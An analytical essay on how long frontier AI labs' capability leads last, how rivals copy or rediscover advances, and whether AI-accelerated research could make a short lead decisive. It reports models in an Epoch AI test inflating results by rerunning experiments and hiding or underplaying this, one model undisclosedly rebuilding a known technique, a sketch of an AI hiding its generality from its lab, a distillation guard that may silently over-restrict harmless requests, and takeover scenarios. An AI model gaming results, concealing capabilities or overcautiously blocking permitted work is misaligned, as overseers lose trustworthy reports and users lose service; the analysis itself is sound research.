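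Several well-known advances stayed with one lab for much longer than the reasoning models did. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. About a year later, Huawei and Naver announced models of similar size that worked mainly in Chinese and Korean, respectively. DeepMind published Gopher, a larger English-language model, in December 2021. It had apparently finished training Gopher about a year earlier, which would cut OpenAI's lead from 18 months to about seven.

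GPT-4 is a clearer case. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Google announced Gemini Ultra, which it rated slightly above GPT-4, in December 2023, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Measured from GPT-4's release, the lead was nine months to a year. During that time every lab in the field knew what GPT-4 could do, and several were spending heavily to match it.

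DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a protein-structure contest in November 2020, far ahead of around 100 other groups. Nobody had matched it when DeepMind published the method and code in July 2021, although a university team working from DeepMind's brief public description had come fairly close. Christiano could reasonably reply that these were mostly small academic groups, like the programmers AlphaGo overtook.

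In February 2024 Google introduced a version of Gemini that could take in a million tokens at once, the length of several long novels. OpenAI had nothing comparable on sale until April 2025. Google's lead may partly reflect its rivals' choices. Anthropic said in March 2024 that its Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens, but it didn't offer that much to customers generally until August 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether a lab is behind or has decided that matching a rival isn't worth the cost.

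The record is also biased in the other direction. If a lab keeps a useful trick secret and no rival finds it, outsiders won't know to list it, so advances that only one lab has made are the most likely to be missing. Amodei's remark that companies occasionally find a tenfold improvement is about secret advances, and outsiders can't check how many of those the other companies also had.

The advances that gave short leads were cheaper to reproduce than those that gave long ones, a difference people could look for in advance. Instruction tuning and the training behind reasoning models were cheap additions to large models that several labs already owned, so a rival that recognised the idea could copy or rediscover it quickly. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were expensive to build. To match them, a rival had to buy the chips, assemble the data and learn to run training at a scale it had never attempted, and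 knowing that it could be done saved little of that work. Christiano expected rivals to notice such a long project in time to respond. They did notice GPT-4, but most of a year passed before any of them caught up.

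## How rivals copy an advance and how fast they catch up

Christiano's argument relies on rivals that search well, but rivals can also keep up by copying. A lab that wants to stay ahead can make copying harder, for example by publishing less or hiding its model's reasoning.

### Papers and people

Rivals can learn nearly everything about an advance from a detailed paper. Google's 2017 transformer paper included the design, the training settings and experiments on which parts mattered. The leading American labs now disclose much less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and compute. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying its most strategic papers on generative AI by six months. Epoch AI's table of models lists training compute for many recent open-weight models but for very few closed ones. DeepSeek and some other Chinese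 developers still describe their methods in detail, but the leading labs can read those papers too, so publication no longer mainly helps the labs that are behind.

Researchers who move to a rival lab bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep an enormous training run from crashing. They can still switch labs partly because California, where most of the American labs are, doesn't enforce agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million.

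Meta moved closer to OpenAI after hiring new staff. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 in April 2025, 14 points behind OpenAI's best model at the time. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155, and the gap had halved to 7 points. The hiring doesn't explain all of this gain, because Meta was also buying huge numbers of chips and Muse Spark, unlike Maverick, reasoned before answering.

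### Weights and distillation

A developer that releases a model's weights (its parameters) gives away the capability itself. Rivals can run the model, study its design and train it further, although they usually don't get the data. Some of the biggest developers of open-weight models have stopped releasing the weights of their best ones. Meta let anyone download Llama 4 but kept Muse Spark to itself, and Alibaba has withheld the weights of Qwen3.7-Max, its strongest model in Epoch AI's table. The open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025 scored more than nine points below GPT-5, which came out two days later. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, still release their strongest models.

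Rivals can use distillation without the leader's help, as long as they have access to its product. DeepSeek tested the method by training the same 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model in two ways. The model scored 47% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning, in which it learned from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. It scored 73% after learning to imitate worked answers from DeepSeek's own R1, which itself scored 80%. Distillation can keep a follower close to the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake it.

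Distillation also happens on a large scale now. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists distillation and private data from human experts among the important sources of recent progress. A rival can't download that private data, but it can get some of the benefit by imitating a model trained on it.

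Besides hiding their models' full reasoning, labs now try to detect copying. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has a guard against distillation. Osmani, an engineer who writes about AI coding tools, notes that Anthropic keeps the mechanism secret because describing it would help people get around it. The guard may also make the model respond more cautiously to ordinary customers' harmless requests, without any notice to them.

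### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A rival can also learn simply that something works, as other labs did from o1. Secrecy does little to prevent this once a product is on sale, and people talk about the work even before then.

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem began with this kind of talk. The equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On September 1, 2026, its researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two of the institute's prize problems. They had been training a new internal model since August 28 and had seen its mathematics improve sharply, so they set it to work on all the open prize problems at once.

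About 100 agents first solved an easier problem for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. It also passed useful findings between groups of agents. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents and finished on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started.

The rumor turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating with Buckmaster privately. It was wrong. They had solved a version of the Euler problem in which a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, not the prize problem. OpenAI didn't learn this until it had its own proof. A false report that the problem had been solved was enough to get OpenAI to work on it, and OpenAI solved it using 130 billion tokens.

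Buckmaster gives the rumor a larger role. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, he says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the pair's unpublished work. The official problem can be settled in several ways, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had chosen the one that allows an outside force. Hardly anybody else was trying it, so Buckmaster was suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof also used a force. He had also been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. He did not accuse OpenAI of using them and said he didn't know whether it had.

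OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. It says it gave every official version of the problem to separate groups of agents, which would explain how some came to work on the forced version. In its announcement, OpenAI said it thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Smithsonian Magazine, it later said that Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, even through training.

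The proofs alone don't show whether OpenAI copied the pair's work. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's system solved the Euler problem by different means from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof uses a similar method. OpenAI's Euler result also needs no outside force, so it can't be a plain copy. Copying isn't needed to explain the similarity between the Navier–Stokes proofs, because both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already published, as Quanta Magazine points out. The European Mathematical Society (2026) traces OpenAI's solution to the same two mathematicians and to Fan Zheng. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found those papers unaided.

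A shared source, a rumor or leaked drafts could therefore each have led to much the same proof. Determining which did would require OpenAI's prompts and a record of its training data. OpenAI offered to show the pair its prompts, but those wouldn't show what the model was trained on. The question was hard to settle even though the event was only days old and every participant was alive and keeping electronic records. Merton had far less evidence for most of his cases.

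Even if OpenAI's account is complete, the two efforts were not fully independent, because the rumor determined when OpenAI started. But OpenAI still had to find the proof itself, and a lab that can do so with only a false hint and five days must already have been very close. The crowded-field argument requires only that rivals be that close.

### How much labs keep to themselves

If labs had large private advantages, some of them should get much more out of the same compute than others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for this in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and estimated its training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens it learned from. They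 then fitted this equation:

ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here *y* is the score after a correction for guessing. Ten times the compute raises the left-hand side by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to about 69%. The period effect measures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect measures each developer's "secret sauce". Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The period effect for the latest models is 0.69, so shared progress since the start had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute.

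Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, while the period and the developer together accounted for about 21%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. When Mertens and colleagues included only the 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rose to 45%. The developer's share ranged from 14% to 34%, depending on which models they included, so developers do seem to have private advantages.

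They mattered much less for the best score at the time, which rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 on the equation's scale. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while GPT-4.5's lower efficiency than OpenAI's usual models subtracted 1.3. On these figures, OpenAI got ahead mostly by using more compute, which a rival can buy, rather than through methods a rival would have to discover or steal.

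The figure for GPT-4.5's compute, however, is an outsider's guess. It is eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, which xAI released several months later. If the guess were ten times too high, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, and most of GPT-4.5's strange inefficiency would disappear. Compute would still be the largest factor, as it was when Mertens and colleagues left out every model whose compute figure came from that source.

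The estimates for single developers are harder to believe. Compared with small developers, Microsoft is estimated to be 60 times as efficient, Nvidia about the same as Microsoft, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times as efficient. But Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text written by bigger models, and Nvidia made its Minitron models by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. The equation includes the compute used to train the small models but not the larger ones, so some of the efficiency that seems to come from proprietary techniques is due to distillation. OpenAI's estimated advantage is about tenfold, but the margin of error is so wide that it may have had no advantage.

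The study also leaves out reasoning models, because nobody outside the labs knows how much compute they use while answering. It therefore misses the best-known private advantage of the period, which OpenAI had in late 2024. Mertens and colleagues report that when they add the ten reasoning models they had excluded, scale accounts for less of the progress at the frontier but remains the largest factor. The "compute" term also partly reflects skill, since a lab has to know how to run a giant training job before extra chips are of any use.

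### How long leads have lasted

GPT-3 and GPT-4 both had long leads. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until February 2024. Seventeen models held the lead over the next two years and four months, half of them for less than about seven weeks.

Those seven weeks understate the labs' leads, because a lab often replaced its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then gave way to o1, which led for another 98, so OpenAI was in front for more than six months. A better measure is how long each capability belonged to one lab. The scores and release dates in Epoch AI's table give these gaps for some of the leading models:

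| Model that reached the level first | Next lab's model at that level | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic, February 2024) | 352 days |
| o1 (OpenAI, December 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | 98 days |
| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) | Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | 84 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | 103 days |
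| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, December 2025) | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI, December 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) | 56 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI, March 2026) | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, May 2026) | 84 days |

Since GPT-4, the typical gap has been closer to three months than to seven weeks. Many score differences are smaller than the index's margin of error, so individual gaps could easily be some weeks longer or shorter.

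Open-weight models are further behind. The best one in the table, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 152.7 in June 2026, seven months after Gemini 3 Pro became the first model of any kind to reach that score. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max, was six months behind by the same measure. DeepSeek's V4 Pro took eight and a half months to match GPT-5, but it used about a seventh of the compute, if Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is right. Chinese developers have to economize on compute. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

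OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their methods, yet they match each other's advances within about three months. The Chinese developers whom Anthropic accuses of large-scale distillation take at least twice as long to catch up. If copying were the main reason for short leads, the labs that copy most should be the closest behind. A lack of chips also slows the Chinese developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying. Still, it suggests that the leading labs keep up with each other mainly by doing the same research at the same time, helped by the staff who move between them.

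### Eight days in November

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. It scored 174 on the index, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that lead is a little over four months of progress. By November 17, Epoch AI rated OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, calls them the two models at the top of the index.

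OpenAI can't have copied Fable 5.2 in eight days. It would have had to collect a huge number of answers, retrain a model on them, check the result for safety and prepare it for millions of users. Training and testing a frontier model normally takes months, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have been nearly finished when Fable 5.2 came out. OpenAI may have learned from earlier Claude models, or from people who had worked on them, but it reached this level by its own work. Anthropic's lead lasted about a week, although Fable 5.2 represented four months' worth of progress.

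Anthropic may not have been ahead when it broke the public record. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September, two months earlier, it described the internal model behind the proof as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so it already had something better than the public record. Anthropic also had stronger models than it sold. It described the first Fable as a Mythos-class model that it had made safe for general use, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* notes that outsiders couldn't evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. The order in which labs release models partly reflects how cautious they are and how badly they want to answer a rival.

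One case in the table shows the difference between having a model and selling it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. Grok 4 matched it 84 days after the release, but 201 days after the announcement, and OpenAI must have had some version of o3 before announcing it.

A model's score can also rise without any work by its lab. Lee gives Astra 166 points and Fable 5.1 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By the autumn, after Epoch AI had refitted its index, they had 169 and 166. Astra's three-point gain is more than half of the margin by which Fable 5.2 set its record. Epoch AI now also estimates how likely one model is to be better than another. Bogaart and colleagues put the chance that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%, but the chance that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72%.

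### Leads in a single skill

Two labs can have the same average score while each is well ahead on some tasks. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 88% of the toughest group in June 2026, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5. A few months earlier, Anthropic had been far behind the leaders, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring below 10%. Anthropic had lost the lead by early September at the latest, when OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%.

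Anthropic's advantage in software engineering lasted longer. Lee scores Fable 5.1 at 167 and GPT-6 Astra at 164 on the software engineering part of the index, although Astra led overall. OpenAI still hadn't fixed the weakness nearly three months later. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) called GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, even though it ranked first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the same model second overall on its own index. Which lab is ahead depends on what a benchmark tests and how much weight it gives each part.

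An advantage in programming deserves more attention than most, because AI labs depend on software. People worried that one lab will make a jump its rivals don't share have reason to track the skills that help a lab do its own research, and an average over 50 benchmarks measures those skills poorly.

Governments in 2026 have worried most about AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but gave it only to selected organizations because it was so good at this. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later, and the UK's AI Security Institute found the two models about equally capable in its hacking tests. The gap was again much too short for copying, so the two labs had built the same dangerous ability in parallel. Holding Mythos back gave the world about two weeks before a rival's product could do similar things.

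In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated that the best open-weight model was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. When a browser's developers publish a security fix, an attacker can study it to learn what the flaw was, then attack people who haven't yet updated. In a later test by Epoch AI, Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 built such attacks against six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. The web pages it built could read files from a visitor's computer. It failed against Chrome, and working backwards from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw. But because anyone can download GLM 5.3, nobody can withdraw it or refuse access to particular users, as a closed lab can with its own models.

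## Whether a short lead could still be decisive

Since GPT-4, the leading labs have typically matched each other's models within about three months. Whether a lead that short could be decisive depends on how much progress the leader makes before anyone catches up, so the same lead could matter far more if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

### How much progress fits into a lead

Suppose one lab is six months ahead of its only rival, so its advantage is half a year of progress at today's pace. Its research then starts to run ten times faster. What happens next depends on when the rival speeds up too:

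| When the rival also becomes ten times faster | Leader's advantage after six months, in progress at today's pace | Time the rival then needs to cover that distance |
|---|---|---|
| On the same day | Half a year | 18 days |
| Six months later, on reaching the level at which the leader sped up | 5 years | 6 months |
| Never | 5 years, and still growing | 5 years |

If the speed-up comes from a product that every lab can rent, the same-day case is the closest match, and the lead almost disappears. If it comes from each lab's own AI, the rival has to wait until its AI is as good, and a six-month lead becomes equivalent to a five-year one. For comparison, five years before late 2026, GPT-3 was still OpenAI's best language model.

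### Kokotajlo's argument and its correction

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff. He started from Christiano's expectation, which he summarized as the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Since the Industrial Revolution, he thought, a country 30 years ahead of all the others could have conquered them. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If technology moved 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years would give the same advantage, and leads of that length are common.

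The leader would then have to hold its lead for a few years. Kokotajlo thought the leader could do this by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everything its rivals published. Leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, because they would still depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still finished its bomb four years after the Americans.

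Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, withdrew a central step of this argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 30 a year, so the lead is three years. If both then find ideas ten times faster, the rival could find those 90 in less than four months, and the leader would need to be 900 ideas ahead to keep a three-year lead.

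Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars speeding up on a ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. If a strong wind, representing public research, supplies most of the acceleration for both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks. Similarly, if the leading project makes 10% of its own progress and gets the other 90% from discoveries that anyone can use, its lead in time shrinks sharply as the whole field speeds up. He concluded that holding a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the 20th century.

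The correction is sound, but its strength depends on how much of a lab's progress comes from outside. The 90% figure was an illustration, and frontier labs publish much less now than they did in 2019. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each make most of their progress in house, they are closer to the identical cars. A three-month lead would then stay at three months, but after a tenfold speed-up it would amount to two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace. A commenter asked whether the power to take over depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If it does, the leader becomes more dangerous as everyone speeds up, even though its lead in time doesn't grow.

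Kokotajlo also kept a weaker version of the claim. He thought it would probably be enough if one corporation was doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

### Trade and coalitions

Christiano had already made a different objection to the 2019 argument, which was that a project has to trade because it needs chips, electricity and other people's technology. If AI were already transforming the economy, projects that sold their work would grow much faster than one that used its discoveries only in house. A secretive lab could start with the best ideas and still fall behind as its rivals' budgets grew.

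Another commenter pointed out that a company can sell the use of an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI labs now routinely do this with their models, so the need to trade puts less pressure on the leader to share its methods than Christiano's reply suggests. Selling access does let rivals distill the model, though.

Kokotajlo thought a government could avoid the pressure altogether by taxing the AI industry and spending the money on one secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if its AI could help it gain control of one through lobbying and activism.

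The labs behind the leader could also pool their work. Kokotajlo doubted that they would, since the world's second to tenth most powerful countries could gang up on the strongest and usually don't. The labs would also have to keep what they shared from reaching the leader. Christiano didn't see why anyone would have to organize a coalition, because companies that trade with each other already benefit from each other's discoveries. This is only partly true of AI labs, which buy similar chips and hire each other's staff but don't sell each other their training methods.

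### When the searchers are copies

The crowded-field argument assumes that the searchers are people in competing teams. But a lab with a good enough model can run thousands of copies of it as researchers, more than it could hire. That makes the field more crowded in one sense, but the copies all work for the same lab. Rivals can hire away a lab's human researchers and learn what they know, but they can't do this with the copies.

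Copies of one model also have the same training, so they are likely to overlook the same things. Suppose the models at two labs each miss a tenth of all useful ideas, independently, and each lab runs enough copies to find everything its model can find. Both labs find 81% of the ideas, just one of the two finds another 18%, and neither finds the last 1%. If both labs used the same model, both would find 90% and neither would find the other 10%. Equal access to the same AI therefore makes simultaneous discovery more common, but it also leaves more ideas for an outsider who thinks differently.

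An experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect gives some early evidence about what such searchers find. The company had agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. It suspected that agents in its earlier experiments had relied too heavily on changes other people had already proposed, so this time it cut off their internet access. None found a fundamentally new method, and everything that worked resembled something in the literature. But some models did far better than others at choosing experiments, running them carefully and interpreting noisy results, with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 well ahead. If this is typical, labs' agents will mostly find the same familiar kinds of improvement, but a lab with a better model will find them sooner.

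More copies of an automated researcher don't help much if nobody can test their ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, note that language models often propose research ideas that look plausible but don't work. Their system writes the code for each idea and tests it on a large number of chips. A lab with 10,000 automated researchers would need to run such tests constantly, so the lab with the most spare chips might gain more than the one with the most copies.

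Automation also changes which improvements are easy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that faster research uses up the easy improvements faster, which supports Christiano's second step. But a tedious improvement that would take people two years may be easy for a lab whose agents can do it in a week, and still out of reach for a lab without such agents.

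Whether this gives one lab a jump the others don't share depends on how similar the labs' tools are, and so far they seem similar. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout the development of new models to debug, improve training systems and run experiments. Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI was helping to build the next generation of AI across the industry (Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that autumn also suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic had comparable automated mathematicians.

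### The speed at which AI takes over

Christiano argued that no lab should suddenly become ten times faster. A system that could foom in a month should come before one that could do it in a day, so he thought AI would first take over AI research at about the speed people had already reached. He expected methods to double in efficiency about every year while people did the work, and about every six months once AI did most of it. After that, each doubling would tend to take less time than the last. If each took half as long as the one before, the whole series, starting with the six-month doubling, would fit into a year.

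A commenter on the 2021 transcripts suggested a simpler model, in which the quality of AI, *A*, improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *H* + *rA*

Here *H* is the contribution from people, which stays constant, and *rA* is the contribution from AI, which grows as AI gets better. If *A* starts at zero, the total rate of progress after time *t* is *H*e^(*rt*). When *rA* equals *H*, AI contributes as much as people do, and progress is twice as fast as people could manage alone. The pace doesn't jump at that point, and if AI takes two years to reach it, the pace keeps doubling every two years. Christiano agreed that this was the right kind of model, though he thought progress would speed up more sharply than it implies.

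Yudkowsky objected that people have no experience of anything like self-improving AI, since a person can't read their own source code or make copies of themselves and experiment on the copies. He sketched a lab whose AI has been helping with a dozen small projects. The lab then sets the next version to work on improving itself, sees good results and gives it ten times as much computing time. The AI becomes more deeply general than its predecessors and hides this from the lab. He offered the story only as one possibility, but it shows a gap in Christiano's reasoning. A slower takeover happens first only if somebody uses the weaker AI for research, with enough chips to make a difference.

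In 2026 the labs are doing that, which makes a long period of unused potential less likely than it seemed in 2021. Their work doesn't rule out the deeper kind of generality Yudkowsky had in mind, because a threshold like the nuclear pile's could lie beyond anything the labs have reached.

### Can a model rediscover what people found?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can make an advance in AI research without human help. Epoch AI chose a recent paper on SDPO, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. It then selected two strong models whose training data didn't include the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each had to develop a new training technique that beat a strong existing one. The models had no internet access, and each got 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to using 1,000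 chips for three hours. Any new technique that gave as large a gain as SDPO would have counted.

Neither technique came close to matching SDPO. On a generous count, Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, it achieved only 15% of the gain, and even that seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

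Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, although their own reasoning shows they knew this was misleading. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

Access to the paper helped models less than expected. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen it in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several bad results. Neither model matched the paper's result, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the full text.

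So if a lab had kept SDPO secret in mid-2026, a rival couldn't have caught up just by giving one of these models 3,000 GPU-hours to work on the problem. The rival might have struggled even with a stolen copy of the paper. The same weakness limits the leader, whose own agents wouldn't have found SDPO either. But this is only one technique, and Epoch AI chose it knowing that it worked. A human team that hadn't read the paper might also have failed with the same computing power, since most research ideas fail. And a frontier lab can give its agents vastly more computing power than Epoch AI could.

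The result seems strange given that models solved famous problems in the same months. The likely reason is that computers can check proofs reliably, while a small gain in training is easy to confuse with luck. Automated search should therefore lead to simultaneous discoveries in mathematics and automatically testable code before it does in areas of AI research where experiments are slow and noisy.

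### The speed-up at Anthropic

A model that can't complete a research project can still help people complete theirs faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure this effect inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment between August and October 2026. The team examined test results for released and unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that extra training compute didn't explain this, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

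The estimate is rough. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when the team included other labs' models. The drop might mean that Anthropic had sped up more than its rivals, but in this assessment the team had data on unreleased models only from Anthropic. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear right answers, the kind models are best at.

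Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. That is roughly what one gets by counting 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is 1.74), so it is not a separate measurement. Their group, the AI Futures Project, includes Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been its most aggressive. Less than three months earlier, his version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

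The update's forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than replace them with the world's best human team working without AI. Their methods give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods start from METR's assessment of one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

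Even a doubling of AI progress would imply a much larger speed-up in researchers' labor, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and in a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for some uncertainty about the original estimate, Cotra gets a factor of 4 to 9 for labor, then raises it to about 10 because the easy improvements are running out. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

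The same reasoning shows how far the labs are from the tenfold speed-up in the example above. Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3 implies that methods normally account for between half and two thirds of progress. For progress to be ten times as fast with no extra growth in compute, methods would have to improve roughly 15 to 19 times as fast, and researchers would have to work 200 to 360 times as fast. If progress is now twice as fast as before, as estimated, a three-month lead equals about six months of progress at the old pace, which is uncomfortable for a rival but probably not decisive. However, Cotra warns that the speed-up could compound very quickly, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it growing over the next year.

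### What labs hold back

A lab can use its best model for research before anyone outside has access to it. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that in early November 2026, a start-up's research system proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing. The system ran on an Anthropic model that the public couldn't use, and it had the proof by the third day.

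Public releases can also hide a change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single step up, at Mythos, and otherwise a steady rate of progress. That reading no longer fit the data after METR added internal models.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a legal limit on this private use as part of a broader plan for AI legislation. A lab would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly stronger model to make future models more capable. In the meantime, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait after it trains each model that advances the frontier. The rule covers only research on capabilities.

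Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called Anthropic's offer inadequate because the waits would add up to only 12 weeks even if six more generations of Claude separated the start of runaway self-improvement from its most dangerous stage. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, was less critical. His group's model predicts that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait by about two months.

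A lab that waits to use a new model can still use its previous one, so it loses less progress than the length of the wait suggests. Suppose the old model makes research eight times as fast as people alone and the new one makes it ten times as fast. During a two-week wait, the lab would make 112 days of progress at the human pace instead of 140, a loss of 28 days. But Anthropic's lead with Fable 5.2 lasted only about a week. If a rival is that close and doesn't wait, it could start using an equally good model for research first. A rule that made every lab wait would prevent this and give labs that are behind time to catch up before the leader's new model could widen the gap.

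### What outsiders could see of an unshared jump

If one lab pulled far ahead, people might first notice through its results, such as a run of famous proofs that no rival could match. They might also see a product far better than anything else on sale, but only if the lab released one. Large chip purchases are hard to hide, but outsiders can't see how many copies of a model a lab runs on its own research, or how much those copies have improved the next model.

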